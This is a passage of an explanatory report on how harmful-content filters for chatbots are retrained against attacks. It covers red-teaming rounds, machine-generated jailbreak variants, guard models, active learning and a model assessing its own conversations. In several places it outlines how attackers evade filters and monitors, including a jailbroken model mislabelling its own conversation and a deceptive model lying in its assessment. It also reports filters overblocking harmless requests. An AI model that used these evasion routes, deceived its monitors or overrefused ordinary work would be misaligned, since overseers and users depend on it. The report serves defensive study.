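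Later projects that gave the classifier harder harmless examples did better. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds on hate speech with 20 trained annotators and collected 41,255 entries. From the second round on, half the entries in each round were altered copies, in which an annotator had changed a text just enough to reverse its correct label. One harmless copy reads "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". A classifier that flags "Muslims" and "threat" gets this wrong, as does one that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of hate speech. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests that includes many such harmless look-alikes, rose from 60% for the classifier trained on the first round to 95% for the one trained on all four.

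Retraining in rounds can also go wrong when annotators try to earn points. Some used templates, swapping one group's name for another in the same sentence. The classifier quickly learned to recognise these templates, and Vidgen and colleagues banned them. They also found that the classifier performed substantially worse on text by annotators whose writing was absent from the training data, so it had partly learned the writing habits of the annotators it was trained on.

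Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, found no loss of performance on ordinary data. Their filter checked the output of a story generator and was meant to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. After three rounds of attacks, the final classifier flagged 24.5% of harmless sentences, compared with 25.5% for the original, and each missed 2 of 2,447 harmful ones. Both false-alarm rates are high because the team chose an extremely low threshold, since a story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected. One reason the rate did not rise may be that contractors relabelled the attacks and judged fewer than half of those written by hand to be harmful. The rest went into the training data as difficult harmless examples, which the Facebook loop lacked.

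### Forgetting, and why old rounds stay in the data

A neural network that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned from old ones, because training changes the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The round-three messages contained almost no swearing, so a classifier trained on them alone might stop reacting to swearing. The third step of the loop therefore includes the data from every earlier round and the Wikipedia comments. The Facebook team did not train a version without the old data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

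With the old data included, they found little forgetting. The table shows that F1 on the first two rounds fell slightly after the third retraining because the classifier raised more false alarms. It also caught more of the old attacks: 86 of the 100 in the round-one test, up from 81, and 59 of the 100 from round two, up from 57.

The 32.1 in the round-three row is less reassuring. Workers in that round had to fool the second retrained classifier but not the first, and the first would have caught 22 of the 100 test messages that the second passed. Retraining had fixed some weaknesses and apparently introduced others. Some of this would happen with any two classifiers, since the workers were searching for the weaknesses of only one. Either way, a developer who replaces a filter with a retrained version will let through some texts that the old one blocked.

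Keeping all the old data can let it outweigh the new data. The hate-speech project started with 468,928 existing examples and added roughly 10,000 per round. Its team tested different mixtures of the two on held-out data, and in one retraining they repeated the latest round's examples a hundred times.

### When the attacker can use the conversation

After making it hard to sneak single messages past the classifier, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply that the third retrained classifier would let through. The average score rose from 1.6 back to 2.89, because a reply could now be offensive in context even if it was harmless on its own. In one example, a speaker says they love to read, and the other answers that reading the menu doesn't count.

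The team collected 3,000 of these replies and retrained. A classifier that received the conversation and the reply as separate segments had an F1 of 66.4, versus 59.0 for the same design without the conversation. A simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of individual words, did worse with the conversation than without it, so context helps only a model that can relate the reply to what came before.

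### Attacking the chatbot instead of the classifier

So far the workers had written the offensive text themselves, but a user facing an output filter can influence the filtered text only through the conversation. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) therefore had workers talk to a chatbot for 14 turns, try to draw out an unsafe reply, and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. This produced 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those.

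At first, workers swore at the chatbot, and existing classifiers easily caught the swearing. When new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the chatbots wrote more of them. Workers also improved with practice, within and across conversations. A single short session therefore underestimates what a persistent user can do, which is a good reason to let the same people come back.

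The team then tested several filters on 180 held-out dialogues, with three people judging each reply. When a filter was triggered, the chatbot changed the subject. The last column shows how often this happened in ordinary friendly conversation, where nearly every change of subject would be a false alarm.

| Filter on the chatbot | Acceptable replies | Classifier's F1 on adversarial dialogues | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
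|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| The 2019 classifier, with context | 78.2% | 48.3 | 4.9% |
| New classifier, same training data | 87.2% | 61 | 2.6% |
| New classifier plus adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 80.8 | 0.3% |

The classifier in the third row is "ordinary" only in the sense that it had seen no attacks on chatbots; its training data did include the adversarial messages from 2019. It gained nine points over the older classifier, probably because it started from a better model, which had already trained on a large amount of Reddit discussion. Adding the chatbot dialogues to the training data gained another seven points, or 13 of the 180 replies.

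The comparison somewhat favours the filter in the last row. The test dialogues came from six chatbots, one of which used the filter in the third row, so some workers had searched for that filter's weaknesses. None of the six used the filter in the last row. The last column is better evidence for the method. The filter that caught the most harm also interrupted ordinary conversation least, so adversarial training need not cause the loss of precision seen in 2019.

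A version of the classifier that saw only the latest message still reached an F1 of 78.3 after training on these dialogues. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing attacks on real chatbots rather than from the conversational context. The remaining failures were often answers to innocent-looking questions. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot said that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the best filter let this through. All of Xu and colleagues' annotators were English speakers in the United States.

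### Models take over the attack

People are slow at finding inputs that fool a classifier, and they get slower as the classifier improves. In the story-filter project, workers needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With software that suggested wording changes, the times were 13 and 26 minutes. The increase is a good sign for the filter, but it also means that data for the next round takes about twice as long to collect.

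In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (O'Neill, Miller and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote the attacks and people only labelled them. It was given examples of harmful prompts that had fooled the classifier and wrote new ones on other subjects. Five rounds of 50 prompts raised a small classifier's accuracy from 80% to 98.1%, compared with 85% for GPT-4. However, the harmful test prompts were ones GPT-4 had failed to detect, which biases the comparison against GPT-4 in the same way as the zeros in the 2019 table. The machine-written attacks also lacked variety, because a model given successful examples tends to imitate them, whereas a person may try something new.

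Newer systems train the attacker as well. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for success, to improve the attacker, and adds the classifier's errors to the training pool after each round. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, describe one such system in detail. It starts from labelled texts, mostly English, and works as follows:

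1. The attacking model writes eight new versions of each text in a chosen language, with instructions to keep harmful texts harmful and harmless texts harmless.
2. The classifier scores every version.
3. The versions it gets wrong join the training set, which only ever grows.
4. The program retrains the classifier from scratch on the whole set.
5. The program trains the attacker to prefer versions that fooled the classifier over versions that did not.

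Because the attacker also rewrites harmless texts, the system searches for false alarms as well as misses. The final classifier, with half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on two of the six, including XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Performance improved most over the rounds in Spanish and German. Some of that improvement may be due to more new training text in those languages, since English made up 81% of the starting data and only 13% of the first batch of new text.

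Without a human labeller, a system that collects disagreements between the classifier and the assigned labels can also collect its own labelling mistakes. Suppose the attacker softens a hateful text until it is harmless, but the program still labels it harmful. A good classifier will classify it as harmless, the program will count that as an error, and the text will enter the training set with the wrong label. Deng and colleagues filter the new data to limit such problems, but people in the earlier loops could recognise that a text had become harmless.

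Work from 2026 mostly varies the same design. *CHILLGuard* (2026) trains a Chinese guard model over three iterations and merges the original data into each new training set. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) continue training the previous classifier instead of starting again, and they disguise harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. Their guard model caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine tests and allowed nearly all prompts in six harmless sets. The quality of the attacker also matters. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a chat model became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than when it trained against a 7-billion-parameter one.

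### Whether the rounds converge

If each side keeps improving, the loop might settle down or might go on for ever. Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of theirs settles. They treat it as a game over one quantity, which the classifier tries to make small and the attacker tries to make large:

min over classifier, max over attacker: E[ −log p(y | x) ] − β · KL(attacker ‖ reference)

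Here x is a text the attacker has written and y is its correct label, so the first term is the classifier's average loss on the attacks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker differs from the language model it started as, and β sets the penalty for that difference. The game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. With a suitable β, each pair of updates shrinks the two sides' distance from the equilibrium by at least a constant factor.

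The proof assumes that each side can choose the best possible response from all probability distributions. Real classifiers and attackers are neural networks that learn from limited samples, and the working system trains on accumulated errors instead of the attacker's full output. A more basic limitation is that the penalty keeps the attacker near its starting model, while a hostile user has no such constraint. At equilibrium neither side can improve, but the classifier may still miss a good deal of harmful output.

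Experiments show gains that shrink quickly. *CHASE* (2026) ran three cycles and scored how much harmful help the defending model gave under five kinds of attack it had not trained on. The score fell from 0.272 after the first cycle to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. Meanwhile, more of the attacker's prompts got through, but their quality collapsed, with fewer of them still asking for the harmful thing. A developer who counted only the prompts that got through would have concluded that the defence was failing.

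In *FORK* (2026), retraining lowered the attackers' success rate at first, but the rate levelled off well above zero. The attackers could see the guardrail's refusals and had five attempts. Their average success rate fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% for the remaining two updates. These figures come from the 65 cases used in training, so the guardrail could well perform worse on new cases.

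The same experiment tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, and the newest attacker was not always the most dangerous. The third updated guardrail came right after the third attacker, but the second attacker beat it most often. Two sides can cycle through strategies in this way, each getting worse at handling a strategy the other has dropped. Developers would miss this if they tested only against the latest attacker, so they need to keep the old attackers as well as the old data.

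*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports the longest run with human attackers, though not on harmful text. Over 20 rounds, workers tried to fool a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. On an independent test, a model trained on the adversarial examples was less accurate than one trained on ordinary examples after four rounds, but made 26% fewer errors after 20. Most projects on harmful text have stopped after three rounds, so they may have seen the method's early drawbacks without reaching its later benefits.

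That team stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off, but all their examples were about the same ten paragraphs, which limited what the workers could try. The 2019 attackers also seemed to be running out of ideas until they could use the conversation. When attacks on a filter stop succeeding, a developer should change what the attackers are allowed to do before deciding that the retraining has converged.

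## Finding new harmful prompts in live use

Human testers and automated attack systems look only for the failures they are assigned to find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated attack system meant to match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. The comparison covered only classifiers for biological weapons.

Live use also exposes a filter to harms that nobody thought to test. Users report some of its mistakes, but mostly wrongful blocks, because these annoy them. Someone who obtains a forbidden answer has little reason to report it. The developer therefore has to find the missed cases among millions of mostly harmless messages. The obvious search tool is the classifier itself, which has already failed to flag them.

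### Choosing which texts to label

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system relied on active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the texts that people label next. Markov and colleagues describe a cycle with four steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of live traffic and mask any personal details.
2. Score every text in it with the newest classifier.
3. Pick texts for labelling in three ways: some purely at random, some from those that score above a set level in a category, and some with scores closest to 0.5.
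4. Merge the three groups, label them, add them to the training set and retrain.

Prompts that score near 0.5 are worth labeling because the classifier learns something from either label, whereas confirming a score of 0.99 barely changes it. High-scoring prompts are also worth labeling because they supply harmful examples, which are otherwise rare, and expose false alarms. For example, if a historian's quotation from a hateful sermon scores 0.95, labeling it "harmless" gives the classifier a large correction.

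OpenAI also kept any one source from dominating the batch. It grouped the texts by certain metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. If the groups were customers, one with 10,000 texts would get ten times the weight of one with 100, instead of a hundred times.

To measure the benefit, the team ran the cycle twice from the same 6,000 labelled public examples, once with active learning and once choosing texts only at random. In each of three iterations, the current classifier scored 500,000 live texts, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained the classifier. The table gives the share of the chosen texts that annotators put in each category.

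| Category | Chosen at random | Chosen by active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |

A batch of 2,000 would thus contain about 62 hateful texts instead of three or four. After three iterations, the classifier trained on the actively chosen texts had improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

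They call their strategy quite simple. They did not try diversity sampling, which favours texts that differ from one another, because they lacked the computing power. Without it, many labels can go to near-copies of one insult instead of something new.

### Why part of the sample must be random

The random group is worth keeping, even though it costs as much to label as the other two groups and contains little harm, because those two depend on the classifier's own scores.

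Suppose that 500,000 live texts include 850 hateful ones, the rate in OpenAI's random sample. In 100 of the hateful texts, people use a new coded insult for a religious group, and the classifier scores all 100 at about 0.02. Annotators read only texts that score high or near 0.5, so they don't see these. The retrained classifier therefore still scores the insult at about 0.02, and the same thing happens in later iterations. Meanwhile, the classifier steadily improves on the kinds of hate that already score high or near 0.5.

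Statisticians call this selection bias, and it distorts measurement as well as training. If the classifier catches the other 750 hateful texts, its recall is 88%, but a developer who checks only texts that the classifier scored highly or was unsure about will calculate a recall of 100%. Weighting can correct for uneven sampling, for example by counting a text with a one-in-fifty chance of selection fifty times, but only if every text had some chance of being selected.

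The random group gives every text a small chance of being labelled. If 500 of the 2,000 labels go to random texts, only about one batch in ten will contain an example of the coded insult, and an annotator who sees one may not recognise it. Random sampling is therefore a slow way to discover a rare harm, but it is essential as a check on the rest of the process. It also keeps ordinary traffic in the training data. A classifier trained only on batches that are 40% harmful will tend to overestimate how common harm is and raise more false alarms.

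Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, criticise an earlier system that used an outside classifier to find gaps in a guard model. An attack that both the classifier and the guard model miss goes undetected, which limits how far such a system can adapt.

### Searching for unfamiliar texts

Another approach is to look for texts unlike anything in the training data, whatever their harm score, because new jailbreaks are often unfamiliar. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 100 harmful requests in plain English and disguised each in three ways. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests, but 50% of those wrapped in a scripted scenario, 20% of those embedded in computer code, and 12% of those in an encoded form.

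Their own classifier, a small one with 137 million parameters, measures how far each new prompt lies from its training data:

d(x) = min over c of √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ], where c is "safe" or "unsafe"

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the classifier uses to represent the prompt, and μ_c is the average of those lists for one class of training prompts. Σ measures how much the numbers usually vary, so a difference counts for more where the training prompts vary little. This quantity is the Mahalanobis distance. If a prompt is too far from both averages, the system treats it as new and updates only a small part of the classifier's parameters, which limits forgetting.

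The method found 95.5% of the unseen jailbreaks, with a precision of 96.8%. The classifier then needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. After all the updates, its median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, five points above Llama Guard's. Precision would be much lower in live traffic, where jailbreaks are rare and most unusual prompts are harmless. Training had also included some jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts, which makes the task easier than detecting a wholly new kind of jailbreak.

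A bigger weakness is that this method mainly detects odd form. Ming and colleagues point out that misinformation in ordinary prose doesn't look like an attack, so it may never trigger an update. Their system, which runs behind a commercial guard model sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, looks for unfamiliar meaning instead. A separate language model turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The novelty score is the average distance to the ten nearest training texts:

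s(x) = (1/10) Σ [ 1 − cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ) ], summed over the ten nearest x′

In this formula, φ is the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training texts score when compared with one another. Even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, that would leave about 10,000 conversations in every million, so the system groups similar ones and passes on only groups of at least 30. Sangfor's security staff then decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise. For example, thousands of people may suddenly ask about conclaves when a pope dies, and only a person or a very good model can tell that this is harmless.

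This partly corrects the selection bias, because a text with a very low harm score can now reach a reviewer. The method can still miss a harm that appears only 20 times, because it will not form a large enough group, or a new insult in an otherwise familiar sentence, because the text may lie close to the training data. Sangfor still depends mostly on people. Its staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums, because they found automatic detection of jailbreaks unreliable. Sangfor also learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers. For example, a bank noticed that the guard model was letting through requests for help with gambling.

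### From one jailbreak to a thousand

A developer needs more than one example of a jailbreak to retrain a classifier against it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed having a language model write more examples. They noted that even strong defences had failed within hours of release, so they tested how quickly a developer could block an attack after seeing it, instead of aiming for a filter that resists every attack from the start.

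Their experiment used six families of jailbreak against three generators: GPT-4o, a small Llama model and a small Mistral model. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, checked the prompts. For each family, the researchers showed a language model one successful jailbreak and had it describe the strategy, then imitate the style in requests for other harmful things. They made about 1,000 attempts per family, a step they call proliferation. The variants, together with harmless prompts, then went to five different defences:

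| Defence | What changes after a new jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | The guard model trains on the variants | Best on both the same and altered attacks |
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks prompts that match | Strong on the same attack, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier trains on embeddings of the prompts | Much weaker on altered attacks |
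| Examples in the prompt | The guard's instructions include the five most similar known attacks | Loses less on altered attacks |
| Defensive suffix | A language model writes text to add to every user's prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on the same ones |

With one observed example from each family, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, which simulated attackers adapting to the new defence, by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attacks of each type that previously worked, about four of the same kind and 64 altered versions would still get through.

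A regular expression is a pattern for matching strings of characters, such as a certain phrase followed by any number. The language model refined its patterns until they matched the known attacks and as few harmless prompts as possible. With one example per family, the patterns cut the success rate of attacks from those families more than fifteenfold, because many jailbreaks reuse the same wording. The patterns are fixed, so they stop matching when attackers change that wording.

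The fine-tuned guard's success depended mostly on the number of variants. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the same and altered kinds of attack, when the researchers repeated the one observed jailbreak instead of generating variants, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of variants. The variants roughly halved the attacks' success rate against regular expressions and did little for the defensive suffix. Using a more capable model to write variants also helped the fine-tuned guard, but less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut successful attacks by about 40%, though some more capable models gave worse results than less capable ones.

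#### The effect on harmless prompts

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard's increase was the smallest, but the setup favoured the guard. The researchers set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as the original system, and they trained it on harmless prompts from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the test prompts.

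WildChat is also an easy test for false alarms, because its compilers had already removed inappropriate content with OpenAI's classifier and another automatic tool. Harmless prompts that those tools wrongly flagged, such as arguments about religion, would be missing from the test, and these are the prompts most likely to be blocked by mistake. The experiment does show that a guard can learn a jailbreak's style without blocking everyday requests. It is less clear how the guard treats harmless prompts that closely resemble the attacks.

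#### The delay before the first example

The retrained guard checks prompts, so it is not strictly an output filter. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect the generator's harmful replies afterwards, perhaps with a classifier or human reviewers too slow for live use. In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the replies, and the researchers treated its judgements as correct. The study therefore leaves out the hardest step, which is detecting harmful replies, and a developer who misses one has no jailbreak to make variants of.

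Harmful outputs produced before the repair also get through, so Peng and colleagues limit their claim to cases in which a single failure does little harm. Their method suits a case like a chatbot being tricked into insulting Hindus, because each reply usually does little damage and a repair the next day prevents most of the total harm. It is poorly suited to blocking instructions for a biological weapon, because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs. Even there it could help if attackers need a long series of exchanges, or if they first test a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, and the developer notices in time.

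By 2026, Sangfor was using a similar method in its product. After staff confirm a new jailbreak or harm, they supply at least 30 examples, and language models write about 4,000 new ones, half of them harmless. For a new category such as gambling, the harmless examples are all about the same subject, such as a request for help with quitting, so the guard cannot do well in training by blocking the whole topic. The deployed guard then scores the new examples, and the program uses active learning, choosing more harmful examples if the guard misses them and more harmless ones if it raises false alarms.

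An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. These figures exclude the time a failure goes unnoticed, because an update starts only after someone has confirmed the failure. In the two months from April 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps without staff having to take over. Like CoPE, the system could also be used for censorship. One of the new categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty.

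### When the generator assesses its own conversations

Both methods must first recognise a harmful conversation. In Anthropic's self-assessment, the generator does this. Zhang and colleagues report that it flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones at a 1% false-positive rate. These rates measure its agreement with a stronger language model prompted to judge misuse.

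凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Anthropic trained Claude for this method. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote sample assessments. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to produce similar assessments, calculating the loss only on the assessment so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful conversation above it. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for using a valid format, choosing the right flag, category and subcategory, correctly stating whether Claude had refused, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

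The extra computation is less than 2%, while some separate safety models use nearly a quarter as much computation as the system they monitor. Performance depends heavily on the generator. In a comparison of four model sizes, recall at the same 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an essay on how well guard models and general models recognise misuse, argues that spotting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful general models can do it better. If so, we would expect recall to rise with model size, as it did here.

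Anthropic tested whether Claude could flag harms missing from its self-assessment training by removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud. Recall on the missing subject hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A conventional classifier would be expected to do much worse on a category absent from its labels. But Claude's general training had covered fraud, so the test shows that it can flag a familiar harm without labelled examples, while a harm that is new to the world would be harder to flag.

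#### What it found, and how other classifiers benefit

Self-assessment found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026 it led staff to a group that was using Claude to automate romance scams. It also flagged attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning and cases where Claude took actions the user had not authorised.

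Zhang and colleagues report that the findings helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Reviewers probably checked conversations that self-assessment flagged but another classifier passed, since a confirmed miss is the kind of example that classifier lacks. This avoids the selection bias of ordinary active learning because the choice of examples doesn't depend on the classifier's own score. Harm that self-assessment also misses remains undetected, so a developer still needs a random sample to estimate how much of it there is.

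Self-assessment works much less well as a live block. According to 凤凰网, using it that way lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block which wording to change. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no such signal. Every night a program groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. By the time anyone looks, the user has had the harmful reply for hours, so the method doesn't stop the first offence, but it improves the next version of the filter and helps to identify persistent offenders.

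#### Shared blind spots

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak may have just fooled the same model that reviews the conversation. For example, a user who falsely claims to be a licensed toxicologist could lead Claude both to answer and to record the request as harmless. A small separate classifier understands less of the context, but the jailbreak has not already fooled it.

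There is some reason to think this happens less often than one might fear. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* notes that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", which roughly means that they may answer a request even though they would classify it as harmful if asked. This flaw in a generator helps self-assessment, because asking the model directly after it replies can reveal a judgement that did not affect the reply. The 94% agreement on serious cases also suggests that the assessment doesn't simply repeat the generator's decision to help.

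Ignorance is a harder problem than persuasion. If Claude does not recognise a new insult for a religious minority, it may use the word in a reply and then assess the conversation as harmless. The stronger model that wrote the sample assessments may not recognise the insult either, so training on them would not teach Claude to recognise it. A future model that deceives its users could also lie in its assessment. O'Shei expects companies to keep independent controls alongside self-assessment, which seems right if the controls really are independent. Having members of the groups under attack read a random sample of conversations would add more than a second classifier trained on the first one's labels, which would add little.

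### Privacy

All these methods require the developer to inspect what users write. OpenAI masked personal details before labelling and did not publish its live test data, for privacy and legal reasons. But a person's account of leaving their religion can identify them to people who know them, even after their name is masked. Generating variants from one jailbreak exposes fewer users, though the developer still has to read the conversation that contained it.

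With self-assessment, people read only a small part of the traffic, but every conversation is checked and users cannot see the result. Anthropic's priority scores should keep most false alarms away from human reviewers. The false alarms that reach them may well include intense but harmless discussions of sensitive topics, which users would least like a stranger to read.

Under some business contracts, the provider keeps none of the customer's conversations. It then has no stored traffic to sample or group, which makes misuse spread over many innocent-looking requests especially hard to find. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a public beta, opened to these customers in November 2026, that flags misuse across many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. A flag can alert the customer to a problem, but Anthropic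 cannot use the conversation to retrain a classifier unless the customer agrees to share it.

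## From a score to an action

A classifier only produces a score, so the developer still has to decide how high the score must be before the filter acts and what the filter does then. These decisions depend on each other, because a mistaken block that delays the user by a few seconds is easier to accept than one that ends the conversation.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated, which means that of all the texts it scores at 0.05, 5% really are harmful. Let p be a text's score, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the block does damage only if the text is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which gives this threshold:

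threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, and the filter should block a text that has a 94% chance of being harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule and compares it to a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only the ratio matters, so a developer doesn't have to measure how bad an insult is, but does have to decide how many mistaken blocks are worth accepting to stop one.

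Scores are often badly calibrated for live traffic, partly because training sets contain a much larger share of harmful text. Elkan also derives a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live traffic ÷ odds of harm in the training data)

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is hateful. But if only 0.17% of live traffic is hateful, the rate OpenAI found in its random sample, the corrected probability is about 1.5%. A text would need a score of about 0.97 to reach a true probability of 5%. The correction assumes that hateful and harmless texts in live traffic each resemble those in the training data. OpenAI's trouble with tweets shows how easily this assumption fails, so developers also have to check the scores against labelled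 live samples.

Some developers limit false alarms instead of estimating the harm from each kind of error, so they don't have to put a number on the harm from a chemical weapon. For their 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the prompt classifier and one for the reply classifier. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false alarm rate on longer WildChat conversations, with looser limits on two other sets of prompts. But the limit holds only for the data used to set it, and WildChat is an easy test for false alarms.

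### Why rare harms need very low false-positive rates

Suppose a generator writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.17%, or 1,700, are hateful. A classifier with 90% recall catches 1,530 of them and misses 170. How many of its flags are correct depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Hateful outputs flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,530 | 9,983 | 13% |
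| 0.1% | 1,530 | 998 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 1,530 | 100 | 94% |

Improving recall barely raises precision. A classifier that caught all 1,700 hateful outputs at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 15%.

Whether 13% is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 19, having no filter results in 1,700 × 19, or 32,300 units. The filter in the first row results in 9,983 units from false alarms and 3,230 from misses, about 13,200 in all. It is well worth having by that measure, even though nearly seven out of eight of its flags are wrong. The filter in the second row results in about 4,200 units.

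### What the filter can do with a flagged output

The simplest action is a canned reply, such as the apology in OpenAI's developer guide. It is predictable and takes little compute, but someone whose harmless question is flagged gets no help, and someone probing the filter learns that the last attempt failed. Changing the subject, as Facebook's experimental chatbots did, is less abrupt and suits small talk, but it is a poor response to someone who asks a serious question about their faith.

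Regeneration means discarding the flagged output and having the generator try again. If the generator rarely writes anything harmful, false alarms add little computation. With the story filter that flagged 24.5% of harmless sentences, the generator would write only about 1.3 drafts per accepted sentence. Regeneration is dangerous when a jailbreak makes every draft harmful, because each new draft gives the classifier another chance to miss. With 90% recall and independent errors, at least one of five harmful drafts would get through 41% of the time. A developer who uses regeneration therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and then switch to another action.

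Human reviewers can correct the classifier's mistakes, but they are slow. At one minute per flag, they would need about 190 hours per million outputs for the filter in the first row of the table, and about 42 hours for the one in the second row. Few users would wait for a reviewer before seeing a chatbot's reply, so review works better for deciding what to do about an account, or for finding training examples, than for deciding whether to show a reply.

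### Handing the query to an older model

Anthropic chose a different action for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. When the classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. The company said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct flags and false alarms.

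This action suits a cautious filter because it lowers the best threshold. If an answer from the older model is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the best threshold in the earlier example falls from 0.05 to about 0.005. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin is partly meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets only slightly past the filter reaches material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

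Users soon reported that the filter was blocking harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an Understanding AI article, reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to the older model, though the same question worked normally a day later. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news article from the same week, quotes an immunologist's complaint that the word "cancer" triggered the filter, and lists a bug report about editing the résumé of an application security architect. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes the filter made, but not how often it made them.

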